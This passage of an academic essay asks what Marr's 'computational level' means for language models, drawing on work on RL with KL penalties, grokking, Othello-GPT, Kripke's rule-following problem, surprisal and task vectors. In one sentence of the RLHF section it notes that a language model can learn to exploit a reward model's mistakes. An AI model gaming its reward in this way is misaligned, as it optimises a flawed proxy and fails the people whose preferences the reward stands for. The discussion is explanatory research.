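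A defender of the objective can reasonably reply that if a network is too small to read the code exactly, relying on the prior is the best way to keep its average loss low. Most sentences that people put into code are ordinary ones, so a guess of "changed" will usually be right. On this view, the network's limits explain why it makes errors at all, and the objective explains why the errors tend towards familiar sentences. Anderson had this sort of explanation in mind, and it makes next-token prediction a strong candidate for the "why" in Marr's top level. But next-token prediction only approximates the "what", and how closely it does so has to be measured.

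Izzo measured how closely the probabilities given by the Pythia models, a family of base models with up to 12 billion weights, match the actual next-token frequencies in their public training data. He grouped strings from that data by length and frequency, then sampled from each group. For about 20 per cent of the sample, the match was almost perfect. Many of the best matches were stock phrases in computer code and web pages, which always continue in the same way.

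Some of the worst matches occur because the lookup table has too little data. The words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occur once in the data, so the table gives probability 1 to whatever came next. The largest model spread its probability over many continuations, which is surely closer to the truth about English. Scarce data doesn't explain other mismatches. Among contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, which is enough to establish the right odds, the fit got worse as the range of possible continuations got wider. In the largest model, the rank correlation between the size of the mismatch and the range of continuations was 0.81.

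Chance in training does not seem to account for most of this. Izzo also compared models of the same design trained from different random weights and with the data in a different order. At the two larger sizes compared, the models differed less from one another than from the frequencies in the data. They had learned roughly the same function, which differs from the one that minimises the training loss. All of these models are small by current standards, and larger ones may match the data frequencies more closely, since the match generally improved with size and more training.

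## What happens to the answer after preference training and reinforcement learning?

Next-token prediction, in a modified form, still describes the computational level of an assistant after reinforcement learning, although this training seems to rule it out. Pretraining scores a network on existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response and receives a score for the whole response, so there is no correct next token to predict. But the solution to the objective that developers usually write down also describes a predictor revising its probabilities on new evidence.

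### Where the scores come from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of responses and marking the better one. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model can then score new responses without a person reading them, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, warn that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want. A language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and people often disagree about which response is better. In two studies the paper cites, annotators agreed 68 and 72 per cent of the time.

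Training on some tasks doesn't need human preferences, because a program can check the outcome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, links the rise of reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to rewards based on such checks. In the mathematics tasks in *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), the program extracts the final answer from the model's solution and compares it with the known one. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

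### Reward minus a penalty

If training maximised the reward alone, and one response scored higher than all others, the best model would give that response every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly, since nothing in the objective favours variety. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

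*J*(π) = E[*r*(*x*)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training, and E[*r*(*x*)] is the average reward of the responses *x* that π produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, now taken between these two models. It is the average of log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)) over π's responses. Developers choose β, which sets how much reward is needed to offset a given departure from π₀.

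If the model could represent any distribution, the best one would be

π\*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this in a few lines. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective, so *r*(*x*) − β log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)) must have the same value for every response. Rearranging gives log π(*x*) = log π₀(*x*) + *r*(*x*)/β plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula.

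Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly with probability 0.3 and incorrectly with probability 0.7, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. Multiplying the right answer's probability by exp(1/0.5), or 7.39, gives 2.22. Multiplying the wrong answer's by exp(0), or 1, leaves it at 0.70. Dividing each by their sum, 2.92, gives the optimum, in which the right answer has probability 0.76 and the wrong one 0.24. A model that was always right would earn an average reward of 1 instead of 0.76, but its penalty would be 0.60 instead of 0.22. Its total would therefore be 0.40, compared with 0.54 for the optimum.

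A large β keeps the model close to where it started. With β = 5, the probability of the right answer rises only from 0.30 to 0.34, and it approaches 0.30 as β grows without limit. With β = 0.1, the probability is above 0.999.

Suppose the starting model's 0.3 is made up of two correct solutions, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. For any β above zero, both are multiplied by the same factor, so the first stays twice as probable as the second. As β approaches zero, their probabilities approach two thirds and one third. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this limit the filtered model, meaning the starting model with the wrong answers removed and the right ones left in their old proportions. At β = 0 exactly, however, the objective is only the average reward, which is 1 for every way of dividing the probability between the two solutions, so it doesn't favour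 the old proportions.

### One solution, two descriptions

The most obvious description of this training is that it maximises reward. Responses are actions, the model is a policy for choosing them, and the penalty is a cost that we can fold into the reward. (It is a further question whether the finished model wants reward.)

Korbak and colleagues prefer to describe it as Bayesian inference. The starting model is the prior, exp(*r*(*x*)/β) serves as the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. The arithmetic is the same as in the "chanted" and "changed" example. Here the prior odds of the right answer are 3 to 7, and multiplying them by 7.39 gives odds of about 3.2 to 1, or a probability of 0.76. Korbak and colleagues show that maximising the penalised objective is equivalent to minimising the divergence between the model and this posterior.

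Rejection sampling gives a concrete sense in which a reward can be called evidence, even though nobody has observed anything. In this method, which Korbak and colleagues mention, someone draws responses from the starting model and throws away the unacceptable ones. Suppose they keep every right answer and discard about 86 per cent of the wrong ones at random. Then 76 per cent of the remaining responses will be right. The trained model in the example assigns exactly the same probabilities as a perfect predictor of this edited collection would.

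On the Bayesian description, an assistant can still be a next-token predictor, but it now predicts what the starting model's output would look like after this kind of editing, and it has become worse at predicting ordinary text. If right and wrong answers occur 30 and 70 per cent of the time in the original text, the starting model's average loss on them is 0.61 nats, and the trained model's is 1.08. On the reward description, 0.76 is how often the model should give the right answer, considering both the reward and the penalty, rather than an estimate of how often anything occurs.

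Both of these descriptions apply to a model that outputs next-token probabilities, so we can't choose between them by noting that the model still does this. Both also specify the same ideal function, so they differ only on Marr's "why".

Korbak and colleagues defend the Bayesian description by considering why the training works. Maximising reward without the penalty leads to collapse, while some methods that minimise a divergence without using reinforcement learning do about as well as the penalised objective. They conclude that the training succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. This explains well why a trained model's writing stays fluent and varied, but not why developers reward correct answers rather than, say, long ones. That depends on what they want the model to do. The "evidence" is also unusual in that developers can change its strength by adjusting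 β.

### Where the equivalence fails

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) note in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that some developers omit the penalty by setting β to zero and train on the checked reward alone. The objective then doesn't include the starting model, so the Bayesian description has no prior.

The starting model still matters in practice. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with checked rewards and no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. As it improved on each new task, its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning produced similar improvements but much more forgetting. They explain the difference by noting that reinforcement learning draws its examples from the model itself, so it can only strengthen responses that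 the model already gives fairly often. They also prove, for right-or-wrong rewards and under restrictive assumptions about the model, that such training converges to the fully correct distribution nearest to the starting one. This is the filtered model if the network can represent it.

This result partly restores the Bayesian description, although the model now stays near the starting model because of the training procedure rather than the objective. It also weakens the argument of Korbak and colleagues, because reward maximisation without a penalty did not cause a collapse here. They could reply that the procedure was minimising a divergence all along.

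Even with the penalty, training may miss the ideal solution, because a real network may be unable to represent it. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate model is valid 93 per cent of the time and nearly keeps the starting model's proportions among the valid outputs. The other is valid 98 per cent of the time but puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single output. When β, the penalty's weight, is below about 0.06, the second candidate scores higher on the objective, even though the first is much closer to the filtered model. A developer who lowers β to get more right answers may therefore get a model that repeats the same few answers.

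Kruszewski and colleagues trace this to the direction of the divergence. Pretraining averages over existing text, so the loss is large when a model gives a low probability to anything people wrote. Reinforcement learning averages over the model's own responses, so the penalty is small when the model stops producing some of the good ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) draws the same contrast between supervised training and reinforcement learning, but uses it to explain why reinforcement learning can leave old knowledge intact.

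The software can also depart from the formula. Shah and colleagues found that the usual implementation of GRPO, a popular training algorithm, makes a systematic error in estimating the penalty's effect, so it does not optimise the intended objective. In another setup they examined, the penalty has no effect on average, as if β were zero. Developers may also limit the drift by stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses doubt that the proof of equivalence covers early stopping, though it treats all such proofs as only suggestive about practice.

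### What the training stabilised

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) approaches the "why" differently, by looking at a model's history. The idea comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A frog snaps at small black flying things, and frogs kept this habit because those things were usually flies, which are food. The frog's task is therefore to catch flies, and it fails if it catches something else. In general, a behaviour succeeds when it produces the kind of outcome that made it persist, whether through natural selection, survival or learning from feedback.

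For a language model, the relevant history is its training. Pretraining favours probable continuations, whether or not they are true. In RLHF, reviewers judge whether responses are helpful and honest, so a response can be rated lower because it is false. Williams concludes that the function of a base model is to predict probable tokens, while a model trained with RLHF can also acquire the function of giving appropriate and true answers.

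Williams illustrates the difference by supposing that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A base model that completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" still succeeds, because most people would still write that, but a model trained with RLHF to give true answers fails if it gives the same answer.

Whether a model has been through RLHF affects how researchers should score experiments on it. Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the internal activity of two models so that it matched a city's real location less well, and the models got worse at naming the city's country. Williams objects that neither model had been through RLHF, so the right measure of success was how probable the answers were, not whether they were true.

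The argument depends on what determined the feedback. Reviewers reward answers they believe, so if most of them think the capital is still Warsaw, their feedback will make the model more likely to answer "Warsaw". One could then say that the model's function is to please reviewers. Williams's best reply is probably the one about the frog, that reviewers' approval matches the truth often enough for truth to be part of the explanation. Williams discusses only RLHF, but the argument seems stronger when a program compares each answer with the correct one, though it would then apply only to the kinds of problem the program checks.

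Pretraining remains part of a post-trained model's history. The model's spelling and most of its knowledge of geography persisted because they helped it predict text, and the penalty, where developers use one, also encourages it to keep its old probabilities. By Williams's own test, the more natural conclusion is that post-training adds a function rather than replacing the old one.

### How much does reinforcement learning change?

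Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a base model with 4 billion weights to a version trained on checked mathematics answers. They used 120 problems from the AIME, a demanding American school competition. On a single attempt, the base model solved 10.0 per cent and the trained model 19.3 per cent.

They then ran both models side by side. When both models ranked the same next token as most likely, the base model chose a token in the usual way. Otherwise, they used the trained model's most likely token. Only about 4 per cent of the tokens came from the trained model, yet this mixture solved 18.4 per cent of the problems, achieving about nine tenths of the improvement. Each of these tokens also influenced everything the base model wrote after it, and responses became nearly twice as long.

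Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, produced some of the improvement, raising its score to 13.2 per cent. But inserting "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate how the trained model paused to check its work, lowered the score to 4.5 per cent. Making the base model's most probable solutions more probable did not consistently improve its score on these problems. This suggests that the base model's probabilities did not already contain the information the reward supplied about which solutions were right.

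The base model could still solve many of the problems. Zhang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeded, and by that measure the base model solved 61.6 per cent and the trained model 61.4. We would expect roughly this result if training had mostly made existing solutions more frequent. The mixture of the two models solved 67.5 per cent, but Zhang and colleagues do not take this as proof that training created solutions the base model could never produce.

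The formula for π\* helps to explain why new solutions are hard to get. Training multiplies old probabilities, so when β is 0.5, a solution with a probability of one in a million rises to only about seven in a million. A much smaller β would in theory make the solution likely, but the model first has to produce it during training, and Shah and colleagues, for example, drew only five responses per question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point: if the model never solves a problem, there is no successful attempt to reinforce. It argues that further progress requires some outside structure to make the reward informative.

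*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by improving small steps the model can already perform. It cites studies of artificial puzzles in which training substantially increased the number of problems a model could solve given many attempts. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the long one about 35 per cent of the time. A user who asks only once then has a realistic chance of a correct answer, even though none of the steps is new.

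## Is the computational level the function that the weights compute?

The finished weights of a language model compute exactly one function, however many kinds of training the model has gone through. Anyone who has the weights can find the function's value for a given text by running the model, even without knowing who trained it or why. The main attraction of taking the learned function as the computational level is that it is a fact about the network as it now stands, regardless of its history or use.

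### A definition

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, treats a language model as a fixed rule for turning contexts into probabilities. Let *V* be the vocabulary of tokens and *L* the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. Let *X* be the set of all token sequences of length up to *L*, and Δ(*V*) the set of all ways to divide a total probability of 1 among the tokens in *V*. The learned function is then

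*f* : *X* → Δ(*V*)

and the weights determine its value for every sequence in *X*. The function ends at the probabilities. The routine that picks a token comes afterwards, so two companies that run the same weights with different routines can get different replies from the same function. *X* also contains every sequence that the vocabulary allows, and most of these are gibberish that nobody will ever type.

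Højer uses this definition to argue that language models do not reason in the usual sense. Two logically equivalent prompts with different wording are different members of *X*, and the training objective does not require *f* to treat them alike. A particular model may still treat them alike, but we would have to test whether it does.

### Many functions fit the same examples

Addition modulo 113 is addition on a clock face with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 55 plus 71 is 126, which is one full turn plus 13, so the answer is 13. There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible pairs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 30 per cent of these pairs, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. They gave it the right answers for the training pairs but no rule.

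Addition fits the 3,830 training pairs, but so does a lookup table that gives the right sums for those pairs and arbitrary numbers for all the others. Both have the same prediction loss on the training pairs. Each of the roughly 8,940 remaining pairs has 113 possible answers, so addition is only one of at least 10^18,000 functions that fit the training pairs perfectly.

At first, the network computed something close to the lookup table. Its accuracy soon reached 100 per cent on the training pairs but stayed low on the unseen pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

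Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle, so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations. For a frequency *k*, the angle for *a* is *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network computes sines and cosines of the two angles and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

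It then scores every candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer. One frequency alone would give some wrong answers a score close to 1, so the network adds the scores for five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer to 55 + 71 would score 5, and the neighbouring answer, 12, would score about −2.

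The researchers used this account to follow the change inside the network, measuring how well it did when they kept only the five frequencies and how badly it did on the training pairs when they removed them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised and made no use of these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its performance on the training pairs depended increasingly on them, although its accuracy hardly changed on either set of pairs. The memorising parts then faded, mostly between 9,400 and 14,000 passes. Accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped only at this stage, well after the machinery for adding was in place.

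A defender of the training objective can object that training did more than reduce the prediction loss. Nanda and colleagues also used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and their networks did not grok without it or a similar pressure. If weight decay counts as part of the objective, the objective favours addition, because the adding network fits the training pairs with smaller weights. But nobody could have worked this out from the objective alone, because it depends on how compactly a network of this design can express each function. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes grokking as a competition between memorising and general solutions that differ in this kind of efficiency. This explanation also correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that had generalised goes back to memorising.

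We also can't identify a network's algorithm just by knowing the function it computes. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that researchers have found two methods, which they named "Clock" and "Pizza", in networks that do this kind of addition. Both belong to Marr's middle level, and a network could use either to compute the same sums.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million weights on simulated solar systems. Each of its 10 million training sequences gave the positions of some planets and their sun at regular intervals, and the network learned to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position in solar systems outside the training data.

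The researchers tested whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics, which describes a planet's state using only the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They reasoned that a network that relied on these quantities should also use them on new problems. So they fine-tuned it on small sets of examples in which the correct output depended only on these quantities, then examined how it generalized to other orbits. It often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

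They then trained the network to predict gravitational force, which under Newton's law is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit the predicted forces. For one sample of systems, the best formula was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's law. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

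Strictly speaking, these tests concern functions other than the original one, because further training changes the weights. The original function maps positions to positions, and it was almost perfect on orbits like those in the training data. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a fixed ellipse. A method that continued ellipses would therefore predict the next position as well as one that calculated forces. The two methods would perform differently on other problems, but the pretraining loss did not measure that.

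*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the positions were encoded. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with a separate token for each, so the network began training with unrelated representations of neighbouring positions. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, in a somewhat simpler setting, and varied how many past positions the network could use. They could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from the network's internal activity when it used 100 past positions, and the forces almost perfectly when it used only two. In each case, they could read the other quantity less well.

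Both networks had the same objective, and the one that tracked the ellipse made better long-range predictions. Their functions must also differ, because changing the tenth-last position can affect the first network's output but not the second's. The designer's choice of how many past positions a network could use therefore helped determine what it learned, as weight decay did for addition.

### The board inside Othello models

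In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. When the network had been trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To check for memorisation, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained another copy on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate on the full range of games was only 0.02 per cent.

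They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The best got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 per cent for similar probes on an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activity so that a probe classified one square as holding a different disc, the network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

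These probes were so complicated that the probe, rather than the network, might have been computing the board, a doubt described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed this doubt by showing that a simple linear probe works well if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black or white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-tested such a probe and found it 99 per cent accurate, far better than one could do by ignoring the changes of colour. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

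For the network trained on random games, the three candidates for the computational level are nearly the same. The best predictor of random legal play gives every legal move the same probability, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes this as the function that the network learned. Someone who wanted a list of legal moves would also ask for this function. But the match is imperfect. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1 per cent by the 58th move.

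The candidates no longer coincide when the training games are not random. Li and colleagues trained another copy on about 110,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time. According to Cao and colleagues, an earlier study by Vafa's group found that such a network can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones led it to produce mostly invalid games. Experts rarely reach the positions that such replacements create, so the training loss hardly depended on what the network did there.

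Vafa and colleagues also trained their own networks on random Othello games and tested them on new problems about the board. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When some of the networks were trained to draw the board, the boards they drew often contained mistakes but still had exactly the right legal moves. The networks apparently kept the distinctions that mattered for the next move more reliably than other distinctions. This is compatible with the evidence from the probes, because information that helps a network predict moves need not affect how it learns something else.

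### Is the function too large to state?

The number of possible inputs to a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an input length of 1,000 tokens has 4,699 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Nobody can write out the function that the model computes as a table, and a list of the weights gives no insight into it. Anyone who wants to use the function in an explanation has to summarise it, and the usual summaries, such as "it translates" or "it adds", are names of tasks. Davies and Khakzar (2024) make the related argument in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that, without some interpretation of a network's internal workings, Marr's scheme applies to it only trivially, with the whole calculation from input to output as the "algorithm".

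The addition network is small enough to test this objection. Its full table has 12,769 rows of 113 probabilities, or about 1.4 million numbers. "It adds modulo 113" is a far better description but slightly false, because the network gives wrong answers a tiny probability. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosine waves, the loss on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth of its previous value. "It adds modulo 113" therefore describes a cleaner function than the one the weights compute.

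But a researcher who had never heard of modular arithmetic could find the five waves in the network's outputs and check that they account for 95 per cent of the variation in its scores. So, contrary to the objection, a summary can be usable without mentioning a purpose if it is short and accurate.

A weaker version of the objection still holds. Any summary of a language model will be accurate for some inputs and not others, so someone has to choose which inputs matter. Almost everything in *X* is gibberish, so we would learn almost nothing about how the model handles English from an average over all of *X*. We would have to focus on text like the training data or on the messages users send, and that choice depends on an environment, though not necessarily on a task.

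### Can a system get its own function wrong?

If the addition network had answered 55 + 71 with 40 halfway through its training, it would have made a mistake in addition. But the answer, like the reply "Stop here!" to the coded message, would not have been an error relative to the function that the weights computed at the time, because a system cannot fail to compute the function it computes.

Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In his example, a person has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defined an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her past answers fit both operations. She then answers 125 to 68 + 57. Kripke asked what fact about her makes it true that she meant "plus" all along, so that 125 is right and 5 would be wrong.

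Kripke had two objections to the obvious reply that she was always disposed to answer 125. First, people's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, the function that matches her dispositions will include the wrong sums, and nothing in her dispositions marks them as wrong.

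The learned function is, in effect, a complete list of a network's dispositions. Kripke's first objection, that dispositions are finite, largely fails here because *X* is finite and the network has a definite output for everything in it. His second objection, that dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes, applies in full. Kripke also held that a machine's physical workings don't determine which of its outputs are malfunctions, since that depends on what the designer intended. The designer's intentions help with a cash register but not much with a trained network, because nobody designed the function it learned.

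Philosophers have proposed several ways out, and each has a counterpart for networks:

- Idealise the dispositions, by asking what the system would do without interference. For the finished addition network this works quite well, since its five waves stand out clearly from the noise. But halfway through training, the network contained both memorising and adding parts. Treating the memorising parts as noise yields addition, while treating the adding parts as noise yields something like a lookup table.
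- Prefer the more natural function, as David Lewis suggested. "Plus" is simpler than "quus", and weight decay gives a physical meaning to a preference for simple solutions. Even so, the network memorised first, so what is simple to a mathematician was not what it learned most easily.
- Look to history, as Ruth Millikan did and as Williams does with the frog. Training shaped the network through 3,830 pairs, on which addition and the lookup table agree. A defender of this reply can say that the finished network succeeded on those pairs by means of a mechanism that adds, but that appeals to the mechanism as well as the history.
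- Look to other people. Kripke's own solution, which he drew from Wittgenstein, was that we count someone as adding when her answers agree with those of her community. For a network, the community would be its users, which leads to the task answer.

A supporter of the learned function could instead accept the objection and say that the computational level describes what a system does, while the standard for calling an output an error comes from something else, such as the objective or the task. I think this is the most consistent position, and it fits Egan's reading of Marr. Its drawback is that "the model made a mistake" is no longer a statement about the computational level.

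### The missing "why" and the case of reading times

The learned function also lacks Marr's "why", since we could learn from the unlabelled disk what the network outputs but not why those outputs are useful. Supporters can respond as Egan does, by adding facts about the environment to the theory. For example, giving all legal moves equal probability suits a world in which players move at random. But the theory then consists of a function and an environment, and we again have to choose an environment for a language model.

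A dispute in psycholinguistics shows what can happen when researchers have a function without such a theory. The surprisal of a word is −log *p*(word | context), the quantity that a language model's loss averages. According to Surprisal Theory, words with higher surprisal are harder to process, so people should take longer to read them. Researchers often take the probabilities from a language model and treat the result as a computational-level theory of how people process language. They reason that only the probabilities matter, however a reader or a model arrives at them.

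Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, reject this practice. They compared three small language models on about 3,000 sentences that people had completed with a word. Two of the models, GPT-2 and Pythia, produced very similar final probabilities (correlation 0.92). But in Pythia, the probabilities of the words people had chosen rose gradually from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 they changed sharply at the last layer. The paper concludes that a researcher who picks a model also picks an algorithm, intentionally or not.

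These experiments alone do not settle the question, because a computational-level theory is supposed to hold across different algorithms, as Marr's account of addition does. The paper's stronger argument is that a computational-level account is informative only if we can use it to work out properties of the system that do not depend on the algorithm, and that language models are too opaque for this. Researchers who use a model's probabilities therefore get no computational-level theory, because they cannot state the function's important properties. They also get no theory of the algorithm, because they rarely vary its details to see which ones matter.

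Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also describe an error in a collection of reading times that more than 120 papers had cited. The original release had shifted the data by one position, so researchers trying to explain the time spent on one word were unknowingly using the time for its neighbour. The maintainers advised people to rerun their analyses. The paper argues that researchers should also ask why surprisal had seemed to work so well on the wrong words.

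A defender of Surprisal Theory can say that a model's probabilities only estimate what a reader expects, much as a thermometer reading estimates the temperature. This defence seems fair, but it makes the model a measuring instrument. The computational-level claim would then be about readers' expectations, and it would still need an account of which expectations a reader ought to have and why.

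## Is the computational level the task the user sets?

Treating the user's task as the computational level provides a reason for the computation and a standard for calling an output wrong, both of which the learned function lacks. It also explains why companies build language models and why customers keep paying for them, since people want translated letters and working programs, and few have any use for a low prediction loss.

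Tasks also group outputs in ways that token probabilities do not. If someone asks for "The meeting is cancelled" in French, "La réunion est annulée" and "La réunion n'aura pas lieu" are both good answers, although they share only their first two words. "La réunion est annoncée" looks almost the same as the first answer, but it means the meeting has been announced. A model gives each sentence a probability, but those probabilities alone don't group the two good translations and exclude the third sentence.

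### Designers, users and selection

The word "task" can refer to three kinds of purpose. A designer's purpose is what the maker meant a thing to do. A kettle is for boiling water, even if nobody ever uses it. A user's purpose is what someone does with a thing, such as keeping pens in a coffee mug. A selected function is an effect that explains why a thing persisted. Nobody designed the heart, but animals whose hearts pumped blood well left more descendants, so pumping is its function. Hearts also make a sound that doctors find useful, but this isn't a selected function because it doesn't explain why animals have hearts.

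All three kinds of purpose apply to language models. A company may design an assistant to help with many kinds of request, while a user wants it only to translate a letter. Training also favoured some outputs over others. On Williams's account, this gives the model the selected function of producing probable text and, after RLHF, true answers.

The user's purpose explains why someone runs the model, but not why the weights have their values, because training ended before the request arrived. Popular uses can still influence later models, as children's play influenced Play-Doh. If many customers use a model to fix programs, its developers may train the next one for that. Fixing programs is then also the designers' purpose and a selected function of the new model.

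### How a prompt specifies a task

In an example from Hendel, Geva and Globerson's *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), a model given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" answers "Yellow". If the examples were "Apple → A, Lime → L", the right answer would be "C". The model's weights are the same in both cases, and only the examples differ. Researchers call this ability to pick up a task from the prompt in-context learning.

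The learned function *f* takes the whole text as its input. If *s* is the part that sets the task and *x* is the query, then keeping *s* fixed gives a smaller function of *x* alone:

*f*ₛ(*x*) = *f*(*s*, *x*)

The colour examples and the first-letter examples pick out two different functions of this kind from one *f*. So when a model does a task correctly, the task describes part of the learned function and isn't an alternative account of what the model computes.

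However, anyone can define *f*ₛ for any *s*, including gibberish. The definition would also apply to a network that had stored every answer separately. So researchers have to examine a network's internals to find out whether anything in them corresponds to the task.

### Tasks as states of a network

Hendel and colleagues tested whether a network first extracts the rule from the examples and then applies it to the query. They ran a model on the examples followed by an irrelevant query, such as "Plum →", and recorded its activity at the last arrow in an intermediate layer. They called this list of numbers a task vector. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced its activity at the arrow with the task vector. The vector contained no information about corn, and the second run included no examples, so a correct answer would show that the vector had carried the rule.

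Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that the models had with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor vector, accuracy was 10 to 20 per cent. In another test, the examples in the prompt showed the model how to pick the last item of a list, but the vector came from examples of picking the first. The model gave the first item 78 per cent of the time.

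Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the information to particular attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They gave a model examples with scrambled answers, replaced one head's output with its average output on examples with correct answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, they took the ten heads with the largest effect, out of 448, and summed their average outputs to make a "function vector" for each task. Adding this vector to a query without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J, and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in a larger model, Llama 2 70B. These scores cover only queries that the models already answered correctly when given ten examples.

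The vector for antonyms also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J was given "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with a real word in place of *x*. It continued with the antonym 0.3 per cent of the time without the vector and 67.7 per cent of the time with it. With the vector, the network was in a state for finding antonyms, although any reader would expect the sentence to continue with a meaning. The claim that a network is finding antonyms can therefore be testable, and it can be true when no user has set that task.

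### How far the finding extends

Later work confirms that these vectors still work when the prompt is reworded. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested vectors for 12 tasks, taken from six models, on prompts with different phrasing. For the tasks that worked best, such as forming plurals and past tenses, accuracy in one of the Llama models fell by less than ten percentage points. Models also appear to rely on such states in normal use. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different kinds of heads and concluded that the ones carrying function vectors drive in-context learning.

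The effect is far from universal. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors, task vectors and a third method on up to 36 models, and many of the models did not improve at all.

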